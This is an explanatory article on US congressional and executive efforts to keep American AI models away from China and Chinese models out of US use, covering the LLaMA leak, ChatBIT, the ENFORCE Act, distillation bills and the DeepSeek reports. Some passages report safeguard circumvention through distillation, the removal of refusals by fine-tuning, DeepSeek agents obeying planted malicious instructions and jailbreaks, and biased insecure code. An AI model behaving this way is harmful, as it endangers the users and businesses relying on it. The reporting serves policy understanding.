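# How China hawks in Congress have tried to restrict AI model exports and Chinese AI models

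## Why did members of Congress start to worry about who can get AI models?

Since 2023, some members of the US Congress have written letters, held hearings and introduced bills about who may use which AI models. Most of these efforts aim either to keep American models and their abilities out of China or to keep Chinese models out of American government offices and businesses. The press often calls the politicians behind these efforts China hawks, meaning people who want to cut technology and business ties with China on security grounds. The US government had already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Concern about models came later, and the first prominent letter about them, in June 2023, was about fraud and spam.

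### What there is to control

A trained language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training, which sets these numbers, is very expensive. Anyone who has the file can run the model and can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples.

Companies offer models in two main ways. In a hosted service, such as the ChatGPT app, the model and its weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can refuse a request, fix a fault or close an account. It also receives the user's data, so a Chinese hosted service raises different questions from a Chinese model running on an American company's own machines.

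The other way is to publish the weights, which makes an open-weight model. The term means only that the weights can be downloaded. Most people in the industry loosely call these models "open source", but Meta's Llama models don't meet the definition of open-source AI set by the Open Source Initiative, the steward of the term (Fortune, 2024). The Linux Foundation's rival definition also requires information about the training data and freedom for anyone to reuse the model.

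Once someone has downloaded a model, nobody can recall it. The copy runs on that person's computer without an internet connection, and users can copy it to other computers. The developer cannot see what people do with it or switch it off, and a user with modest skill can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer still has a licence, which is the user's legal promise to follow its terms. Meta's terms for Llama 3 forbid military use, but RSIS (2025), a Singapore research school, said they remain difficult to enforce.

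Even if a strong model's weights stay in the country, developers abroad can copy some of its abilities through distillation. They send the model many questions, collect the answers and train a second model on them. Stanford researchers used both existing weights and distillation to make Alpaca, a chatbot from March 2023. They took the weights of a small Meta model and fine-tuned them on answers from an OpenAI model.

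### How export controls work, and what they leave out

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the US government most of its power to control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the intended use. BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations. Exports to these organisations need a licence, which BIS usually refuses.

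These rules generally don't cover published material. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), unclassified software or technology is exempt once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough. The Linux Foundation relies on this provision to explain why open-source code needs no export licence. But the government has made exceptions before. It still controls some published encryption software, as well as files that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

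In January 2025, BIS issued a rule controlling exports of AI model weights. The rule covered the most advanced closed models but not freely available weights, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. BIS soon announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to another law firm, Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

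### The people and the committees

The two House committees that matter most are the Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The Foreign Affairs Committee handles export-control law in the House, and can amend bills, vote on them and send them towards the full House. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, chaired it in 2023 and 2024. The Select Committee, created in January 2023, can investigate, publish reports and recommend laws, but it cannot send a bill to the floor. Its members have to introduce bills in their own names and get another committee to take them up. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, became its chair in April 2024, and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was the first to serve as its top Democrat.

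The Senate Banking Committee handles export controls, but the best-known senators on this issue do not rely on it for a platform. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has worked through subcommittees of the Judiciary Committee, which can hold hearings and put public pressure on companies. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has chaired the Intelligence Committee since January 2025. That committee oversees the spy agencies and writes the yearly bill that authorises their work.

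The label "China hawk" fits Cotton, Hawley and Moolenaar well, because each has sponsored legislation to end China's normal trade status. It also fits McCaul, who has relied mainly on export licences. It fits Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, less clearly, because he has backed many of the same technology restrictions without seeking a general break in trade. The label is less useful for describing Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who wrote the 2023 letter with Hawley and usually focuses on consumer protection. Hawley himself was at least as well known at the time for attacking big technology companies as for attacking Beijing.

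### The LLaMA leak and the letter of June 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the licence allowed only noncommercial research, and the company would grant access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories around the world. Meta argued that few researchers could afford to train such a model, and that without access they could not study its biases and errors.

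The restriction lasted about a week before someone posted the weights to the message board 4chan, and they spread through BitTorrent file sharing. In *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*, Guzman (2023) described an argument that has changed little since: openness lets outsiders find faults in a model but also lets anyone tamper with it. Meta said it would continue with open research.

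Three months later, on 6 June, Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They were the chair and the senior Republican of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, which had heard testimony from OpenAI's Sam Altman in May. Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) put the word "leak" in quotation marks because their main charge was that Meta should have known the model would get out, given the "seemingly minimal protections". They also wrote that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful risk assessment, and that its documentation gave few details of any testing other than for bias.

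The press release from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), described the company's "vetting and safeguards" as apparently minimal. In the letter itself, the senators only asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria.

That was part of the first of nine questions, with answers due on 15 June. The senators also wanted to know:

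- what Meta had done to track the model's spread and misuse, including any takedown notices
- whether it had considered offering access through a programming interface, or in a restricted environment on its own servers
- whether it had a policy on when a model is too capable, or too large, to release
- whether it had trained LLaMA on the data of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp users.

At the start of the letter, the senators listed the harms as spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. They complained that the model was available to "anyone, anywhere in the world", but did not mention China, exports, foreign governments or military use. They also acknowledged that open models help researchers find weaknesses and keep a few large firms from dominating the field.

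The senators' evidence about LLaMA itself was thin. They reported that it would write a note posing as someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They also mentioned people using it to automate conversations on Tinder, and Stanford's decision to take Alpaca offline after it gave false and troubling answers. The more serious abuses in the letter involved other systems, one of which, ChatGPT, was a closed model. The senators also got a statistic wrong. They wrote that sexual deepfakes feature women 96% of the time, but the headline in their own footnote gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic. Their best argument was that a company can update a central model when abuse appears, whereas a released one "will always be available to bad actors".

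Defenders of open models answered within days, many of them in VentureBeat. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, agreed that people could misuse LLaMA but did not think the risk was unacceptable, because the model was smaller and less capable than the best closed ones. He preferred regulating how people use a technology to regulating whether they can have it. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had earlier built a widely used spam filter, said spammers had far cheaper tools. His company, Together, was building an open copy of LLaMA's training data. Others suspected that closed developers such as OpenAI stood to gain from the senators' pressure, but offered no proof of coordination.

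Two of the objections have lasted. Manning and William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, noted that an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had just released a better open model, so a limit on Meta alone would have changed little. Falcon asked whether the US government was going to tell the Emirates to withdraw theirs. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried about the use of a letter. He said a letter like this regulates nothing but carries an unspoken "or else", and that lawmakers could go on to pressure the websites that host open models.

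Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, but told staff the same week that Meta remained committed to open research. A week later, VentureBeat cited a report that the next LLaMA would be open to commercial use, and Meta released Llama 2 on those terms in July 2023.

In September 2023 the senators published an outline for an AI law, available from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. They wanted an independent body to license developers of sophisticated models, with testing before release. They also asked Congress to use export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to "China, Russia, and other adversary nations". The outline does not mention the LLaMA letter, so the link between the two rests on authorship and timing. By May 2024 McCaul, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi were backing an actual bill, the ENFORCE Act, to give BIS clearer power over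 exports of AI models.

### A Chinese military chatbot

These politicians lacked a case of China's military using an American open-weight model until 1 November 2024, when Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). The article described a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The team had fine-tuned a Llama model into "ChatBIT", a system for gathering intelligence and answering military questions, and hoped to extend it to planning and command decisions.

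ChatBIT was built on an old model, probably the same one that leaked. Reuters identified it as Llama 2 13B and dated it to February 2023, but Llama 2 did not come out until that July. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* is also unclear about the version, but it names Llama-13B as the base model and cites Meta's February 2023 paper. Neither account establishes how the researchers got the model.

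Reuters wrote that ChatBIT beat models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, but Jamestown's account of the paper makes that result less impressive. The rival was Vicuna-13B, another chatbot built on the same small Llama model, and the 90% figure was a claim about Vicuna. Vicuna's makers had in fact compared it with the weaker ChatGPT, using GPT-4 as the judge. ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how far a model's wording overlaps with a reference answer. It also described the US Army Research Laboratory correctly where Vicuna got it wrong, but ChatBIT's developers chose that example. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities or learn whether anyone had put it into service.

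Fine-tuning needs little data because the base model has already learned the language, and an open-weight release spares anyone who downloads the model that earlier training. This weakens the objection from Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, who dismissed the 100,000 military dialogues used in the fine-tuning as "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of word fragments in ordinary training.

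Besides ChatBIT, Jamestown described work at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, where researchers used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. This raised their jamming system's score by about 25 to 31% in simulation. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO were exploring Llama 2 for simulated forces in training exercises, and police researchers were studying Llama for sorting reports. All of this was research on paper or in simulation. Chinese defence researchers found Llama useful and Meta's licence did not stop them, but the research does not show that the PLA gained a capability it could not have built on a Chinese model.

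Meta called any PLA use of its model "unauthorised". A spokesperson said the role of a "single, and outdated" model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI, according to the fuller version of the Reuters story in Dawn, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). Within days, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that Meta would make Llama available to US defence and security agencies and their contractors, although Llama's published terms ruled out military use. He argued that the world would settle on some open standard for AI whether or not America took part, so that standard should be American. Meta extended the offer to key US allies in 2025.

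Hawley drew the opposite lesson, and in January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut AI ties with China. On 9 April he chaired a hearing with a single witness, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director. Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025) reports that she described a "straight line" from Meta's briefings of Chinese officials on AI to China's military models. In written testimony, Wynn-Williams (2025) added that Llama had "contributed significantly" to Chinese advances such as DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models had startled Washington that winter. Meta called the testimony "divorced from reality". Wynn-Williams left the company in 2017, six years before LLaMA existed, so she had first-hand knowledge of the briefings but not of how Chinese developers later used the model. The day after the hearing, Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg again, this time about American national security,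 according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, and wanted him to testify about Meta's foreign relations.

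## Could Congress stop American models and their capabilities from reaching China?

On 8 May 2024, six months before Reuters reported on ChatBIT, McCaul introduced the ENFORCE Act (Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act) with Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi and Susan Wild, a Pennsylvania Democrat. The bill would have given the president new powers, which BIS would exercise, to decide which AI models Americans could send abroad. The executive branch could choose whether to use those powers, so the bill would have banned nothing by itself.

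### What the ENFORCE Act would have allowed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *ENFORCE Act* (2024) would have amended ECRA to let the president require a licence to send a "covered artificial intelligence system" abroad, or to pass it on once it was there. This power would have extended to "items that are not subject to control" under existing law. The president could also have required Americans anywhere in the world to get a licence for activities that might support the design, development, use or repair of a covered system, or for services relating to one. An American engineer at a laboratory in Shanghai might have needed a licence to keep working there, even if no software left the United States.

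Much depended on which systems counted as covered. The Commerce Department would have had a year to write a definition, in consultation with the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Until then, an interim definition took in any AI system, weights included, that "exhibits, or could foreseeably be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to national security and foreign policy. The bill gave three examples:

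- making it much easier to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception.

A model would meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. It could also qualify if it resembled other models that had unexpectedly developed dangerous abilities.

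The sponsors took most of this definition from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and broadened it. The order covered models that had at least tens of billions of weights and that someone could "easily" modify to be dangerous. The bill set no minimum size and replaced "easily" with "foreseeably". This matters most to open-weight developers. They can foresee that people will fine-tune a published model, but they can't know what a well-funded team will be able to make it do. They therefore could not have determined from their own tests whether the definition applied.

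The last clause concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most US sanctions. IEEPA does not let a president block exports of information, such as books and films, unless export-control law already covers them. That exception still refers to a 1979 export law that Congress has since repealed. The bill would have replaced the reference with ECRA, a change the House Foreign Affairs Committee's fact sheet presented as an update. The old wording counted some controls only if they served nonproliferation or counterterrorism, and the bill would also have dropped that limit. Once BIS had controlled a model, its developer would have found it harder to argue that the model was information beyond the president's emergency powers.

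### McCaul's case and the industry's answer

The committee approved the bill on 22 May by 43 votes to 3. In remarks published in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024), McCaul compared AI to the Manhattan Project. He argued that BIS could stop advanced chips from reaching China but "lacks the clear legal authority" to control the AI systems themselves. The committee warned in its fact sheet that a top American company could sell China its most powerful system without applying for a licence.

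McCaul also promised that BIS could control closed systems without affecting open-source models. The bill as he had introduced it two weeks earlier did not guarantee this. It had no exception for open models, and the power it granted over items outside existing controls could have covered published weights, which the regulations exempt.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 members, had asked the committee not to advance the bill in its letter *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024). SIIA argued that licensing would delay or restrict American releases, and that foreign firms with weaker safety practices would take the business. It also said there was no agreed way to measure the dangers the bill described. SIIA added that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, had recommended controls on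 chips and not on models.

Those objections are serious, but SIIA's claim that licensing doesn't suit AI systems because they are "constantly learning and adapting" is weaker. A model's weights stay the same once its developer stops training it, and a fine-tuned version is a new file that BIS could assess separately. SIIA wanted Congress to wait for the reporting process under Biden's executive order, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

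The full House never voted on the ENFORCE Act, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. A bill Hawley introduced that month would have gone further by prohibiting AI exports to China outright.

### Did BIS need a new law?

Within two weeks of the bill's lapse, BIS did much of what McCaul had said it lacked clear authority to do. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt mostly with chips, but BIS also used the rule to control the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, relying on ECRA as it stood. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, since there was little point in keeping them from China when anyone could download something better. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would drop the rule, and no court ever ruled on it.

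So McCaul was probably wrong about exports of weights. ECRA lets the president control exports of software and technology, and BIS treated weights as included in those categories. A more explicit law would still have helped BIS against a court challenge.

McCaul had a stronger case about Americans who helped Chinese laboratories. ECRA already let the president control Americans' support for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, for missiles and for some foreign military and intelligence bodies, but not their ordinary commercial or academic work on a general-purpose Chinese model. The committee warned in its fact sheet that BIS had "no way" to respond if Americans helped Chinese laboratories build AI that could advance bioweapons. This was an overstatement, because BIS could act against direct help with a weapons programme. But it would be hard to prove that a laboratory intended a general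 model for weapons.

### One model, three routes to China

A Chinese software company that is not on the Entity List might want an American model good enough at finding software flaws to fall under both the bill and the rule.

The developer could sell the company a private copy of the weights. The general regulations usually would not require a licence unless the buyer planned certain military or weapons uses. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for any buyer in China, and BIS would normally have refused it. The ENFORCE Act would have allowed BIS to do the same with firmer legal backing.

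The developer could instead keep the weights on its own servers and sell the company access. Export law places few limits on this. BIS has long advised that letting a customer use software remotely does not count as exporting it, and the Diffusion Rule controlled a model's weights but not its answers. The ENFORCE Act could have applied to hosted services through its clause on "services relating to" covered systems. Without such a law, the main barrier is company policy, since several leading American providers refuse customers in China.

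If the developer publishes the weights, the Chinese company can download them. Nobody needs a licence for this under the regulations, or would have needed one under the Diffusion Rule. The ENFORCE Act as introduced would have let the president require one. Because a developer can't publish a file to every country except China, the president would in practice have been deciding whether the weights could be published at all. A licence requirement would also have invited a free-speech challenge. In 2000 a federal appeals court held, in a dispute over encryption exports, that source code is protected speech, but whether weights are also protected remains unsettled.

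### From weights to answers

By 2026 Congress was paying more attention to hosted services, because guarding a model's weights does not prevent distillation.

In early 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that Chinese companies were doing this. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, summarised the reports for senators on 22 April. According to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Anthropic gave the most detail, attributing more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. All three companies that made the reports treated the activity as a breach of their terms of service.

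Toner called the evidence of distillation strong but thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Distillation mostly supplies training data and can't reproduce a whole model, so a company using it still needs chips, skilled engineers and other data. Toner also warned that strict defences would block some legitimate customers, and that focusing too narrowly on distillation could draw effort away from preventing hacking and insider theft.

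The White House issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation, the next day. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in it that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American models. He added that the copies could appear to match the originals at a fraction of the cost, and that copying could remove guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The administration promised to share information with companies, help them build defences and "explore a range of measures" against the culprits, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

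The memo did not commit the government to any penalty. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, complained that the memo gave no detail on enforcement and ignored chips. Copied answers are useful only to a company with enough computing power to train on them, so IAPS wanted officials to consider distillation when deciding on chip exports.

The accusations became more specific. In July a top White House official said Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies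 named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the American models each had used. They said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, since at least late 2024.

The NSA, CISA and FBI disagreed with Toner about how much distillation matters. They called it the "critical core" of the companies' development work, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows only that the companies valued the answers. Measuring how much the answers contributed would require comparing a model trained with them to one trained without them.

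The advisory's timeline also can't be right as written. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after V3 and R1 first appeared. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions.

The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web noted in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that this does not mean the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

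### How the AI Model Theft Act would work

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283 with Moolenaar on 15 April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would not license American models. It would identify and punish foreigners who copy them. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 on 22 April, the day Toner testified in the Senate, and moved the lead role from the State Department to Commerce. The process would run as follows:

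1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, Commerce would identify the foreign companies behind "model extraction attacks" and the brokers who supply them with accounts. It would also look for help from foreign governments and estimate the damage.
2. By day 210, Commerce would report to Congress and publish advice on defences. It would update the report every year for three years.
3. Commerce would post an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" on its website.
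4. Also by day 210, the End-User Review Committee, a panel of officials from several departments, would vote on whether to add attackers, brokers and their majority-owned affiliates to the Entity List.
5. The president could use IEEPA to freeze the attackers' and brokers' American assets and prohibit dealings with them.

The Entity List clause has an odd gap because, read literally, it requires a vote only on attackers and brokers whom Commerce identifies after it completes the first assessment. Nobody would have to vote on the companies in that assessment, and if Commerce took its full 180 days, the panel would have a month's worth of new findings to vote on. BIS could still list the companies in the first assessment, as it can today, and the sanctions clause covers both groups. Huizenga kept the Entity List clause's wording in a later version.

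Sanctions would be optional. Just Security defended this choice, arguing that threatening sanctions is useful only if the president can withhold them in return for better behaviour. The article conceded that the US has a disappointing record of responding to Chinese theft of intellectual property. It also warned that full sanctions would raise hard questions for American firms that build products on Chinese open-weight models, and that an Entity List decision would burden cloud companies with extra customer checks.

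In its cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) predicted that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031 and that very few additional people and companies would face penalties.

IAPS wanted a tougher bill. It proposed barring federal agencies from using the attackers' models and treating extraction as trade-secret theft, which would allow sanctions under another law. It also wanted the government to study whether antitrust and privacy rules stop American laboratories from warning each other about attacks.

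### Who would count as an attacker?

The bill defines a model extraction attack as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also get around access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or violate terms that specifically forbid training on the model's outputs. Officials could infer that purpose from circumstances such as the number of queries, their timing, or their focus on particular abilities. Training that the owner permits would not count.

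The condition about terms of service has drawn the most criticism. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (July 2026), Maldonado supported the bill but objected that terms of service are private contracts that vary between companies, change often and forbid plenty of harmless conduct. Maldonado wanted Congress to limit the bill to cases involving both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to explicitly protect academic research, security testing and open-source development.

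Academics often use distillation, as Stanford's researchers did to make Alpaca. The bill would not affect Stanford, because it applies only to foreign people and organisations. But any of those that carried out an extraction attack would become an "entity of concern", whether Chinese or not. A university in Toronto or Paris that repeated Stanford's experiment against a provider's terms could therefore be put on a public list of attackers. The Commerce Department might well leave the university off, but the definition would not require that.

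Maldonado also worried about proof, since the government would probably rely on what the AI companies told it. The bill protects the companies' confidential information but does not require Commerce to publish its reasons for naming someone. Maldonado proposed a public summary of the evidence for each name.

A broader complaint is that Washington has a double standard. On 1 September the Justice Department argued in court that OpenAI's training on copyrighted writing is fair use, and the distillation advisory followed about a week later. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argued that the government can't consistently defend that training while objecting to distillation. The bill's supporters have a good reply when a company used fake accounts, because fraud is wrong whatever the copyright status of the text. Their case is weaker when the company only broke terms that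 forbid training, since many publishers forbid that too.

In June Huizenga tried to attach the bill to a larger one, apparently the NDAA, with *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The House had passed its version of the NDAA by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). A week later, members of both parties proposed a milder bill under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass Huizenga's bill.

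## What is the committees' case against Chinese models, and how well does it hold up?

The Select Committee accused DeepSeek of copying American models a year before Huizenga introduced his bill. It published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi both signed, on 16 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model. The committee made four charges, including copying, to argue that DeepSeek threatened the Americans who used it. In November 2026 Moolenaar published a second report with Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee. It dealt with a harder problem, which is that many American companies now run Chinese open-weight models themselves and send nothing to China.

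### The four charges against DeepSeek

In its executive summary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) charged that DeepSeek:

- sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a firm that Washington has designated a Chinese military company
- secretly alters its answers to match Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires
- very probably built its model by unlawfully distilling American ones
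- appears to use Nvidia chips, including tens of thousands that exporters now need a licence to send to China.

DeepSeek's privacy policy confirms part of the first charge, stating that the company stores user data in mainland China (Huot-Marchand, 2025, *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*). The app collects chat histories, device details and typing rhythm, and leaves much of what it transmits unencrypted, according to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*. The military company is China Mobile, a state telecoms firm. The committee called the app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", but it conceded that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed" and offered no example of an official using the data. The risk is real because Chinese law lets the government demand such data, but the committee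 did not show that any spying had taken place.

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, objected that American models also take in users' data and that their makers don't explain how they use it. That is a good argument for a general privacy law, but it doesn't answer the committee's point about who can demand the data, since Beijing has far less power over a company in California than over one in China.

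Most of the evidence for copying came from DeepSeek's American competitors. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek's employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and that DeepSeek's answers resembled its own in their "reasoning structures and phrase patterns". Other industry leaders alleged that the employees had used aliases and foreign banking channels to buy dozens of accounts. The resemblance proves little by itself, because the web is full of text from ChatGPT and any new model may pick up its style. The accounts would be much better evidence, but the public could not verify the companies' claims about them. The NSA, CISA and the FBI supported the charge in their 2026 advisory. It is less clear whether the copying was "unlawful", since OpenAI described a breach of its terms of use.

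The two parties worded this charge differently. The majority's release, House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), says DeepSeek "was trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models". The minority's release, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), says it "was likely trained" that way, which is closer to the report's own wording, "highly likely". The Democrats' release otherwise follows the majority's almost sentence by sentence, but it omits a claim that 85% of DeepSeek's answers are manipulated and an accusation of "corporate complicity" against Nvidia.

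The charge about chips rests on an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that DeepSeek had access to about 60,000 Nvidia chips of four types. The committee described tens of thousands of them as "currently" restricted. The total does not show how many chips anyone smuggled, because three of the four types had once been legal to sell to China. The government began to require licences for the H20 only on the day before the report came out, and Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. High-Flyer, the trading firm that funded DeepSeek, had acquired 10,000 of an older type, the A100, before the first controls. Only the H100 had never been legal to sell to China.

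The majority also complained that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had ordered a chip designed to exploit gaps in the rules. Designing a chip to stay within a legal limit does not break the rules, but it is a reason to change the limit. Nvidia answered that it follows the government's directions "to the letter". DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

The committee recommended expanding export controls, enforcing them better and addressing the risks of Chinese models. It called for more money for BIS, rewards and protection for whistleblowers, and a ban on federal agencies buying or using Chinese models. It also recommended preparing for "strategic surprise", partly by having officials track companies like DeepSeek much earlier. This was a sensible hedge and an admission that controls might fail. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank,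 had warned in March against attributing DeepSeek's success to theft and propaganda, because the company had also made its own technical breakthroughs.

### Where the 85% came from

Other accounts changed the meaning of the committee's most quoted figure. In the report, it applied to questions on politically sensitive topics, as the law firm Mintz (2025) recorded. The majority's press release gave it as "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses", and Taiwan News as 85% of content related to Taiwan.

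The number probably comes from Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications. Promptfoo measured how often R1 refuses to discuss subjects that the Chinese Communist Party is likely to censor, such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping. Its staff wrote some questions and used a model to generate more, for a total of 1,360 prompts, about 20 on each topic. Wccftech reported that R1 refused 85% of them.

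This is good evidence that DeepSeek censors these topics heavily. But Promptfoo chose the prompts because it expected R1 to refuse them, so the result doesn't measure the share of all answers that DeepSeek alters. Someone who asks for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula may never encounter the censorship. Promptfoo also counted refusals, which users can see, whereas the committee's more serious complaint was that DeepSeek slants answers without telling anyone. The committee based that complaint on a few examples, including a comparison with answers from ChatGPT and Claude.

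### Running the weights on an American server

The charge about data doesn't apply when an American company runs R1's published weights on its own servers. The charges about copying and chips concern how DeepSeek made the model, so they still apply. They may justify punishing DeepSeek, but they don't show that using the model puts anyone at risk.

According to Taiwan News, the committee described two layers of censorship in DeepSeek's model: a filter that deletes answers before users see them, and biases inside the model. Running the model on one's own computer removes only the filter. When Fortune (2025) ran a small version of R1 on a laptop, the model answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and the repression of Uyghurs, which the online version would not. It refused to answer whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad, but readily answered the same question about Donald Trump.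 This small version was a Llama model from Meta that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, so the test also suggests that distillation can pass a political bias on to an American model.

Researchers have also found security problems. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published tests of three DeepSeek models. Agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, that model complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models. The first result matters most to ordinary businesses,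 because a customer-service agent reads messages from strangers, which could contain malicious instructions. Businesses that know about this weakness can add their own protections.

Two months later CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws about 19% of the time. The rate rose to about 27% when the model was told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of DeepSeek's political training than deliberate sabotage. The cause makes little difference to the person who installs the code, and an ordinary coding test would miss the problem because its prompts wouldn't mention Tibet.

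### Three American companies

The second investigation began on 29 April 2026, when Garbarino and Moolenaar wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. The letter to Airbnb (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) set out their theory that Chinese laboratories steal abilities from American models and then give them away as open weights. They picked Airbnb because its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said the previous October that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). On 31 July the chairmen wrote to the food-delivery company DoorDash, acknowledging that companies may choose Chinese models for their "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization", according to the House Select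 Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

The committees collected documents, written answers and internal evaluations from the three companies. They also received classified briefings, consulted leading AI developers and security executives, and met privately with agencies and academics. The result, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, came out on 20 November 2026. Unlike *DeepSeek Unmasked*, it was the work of two Republican chairmen.

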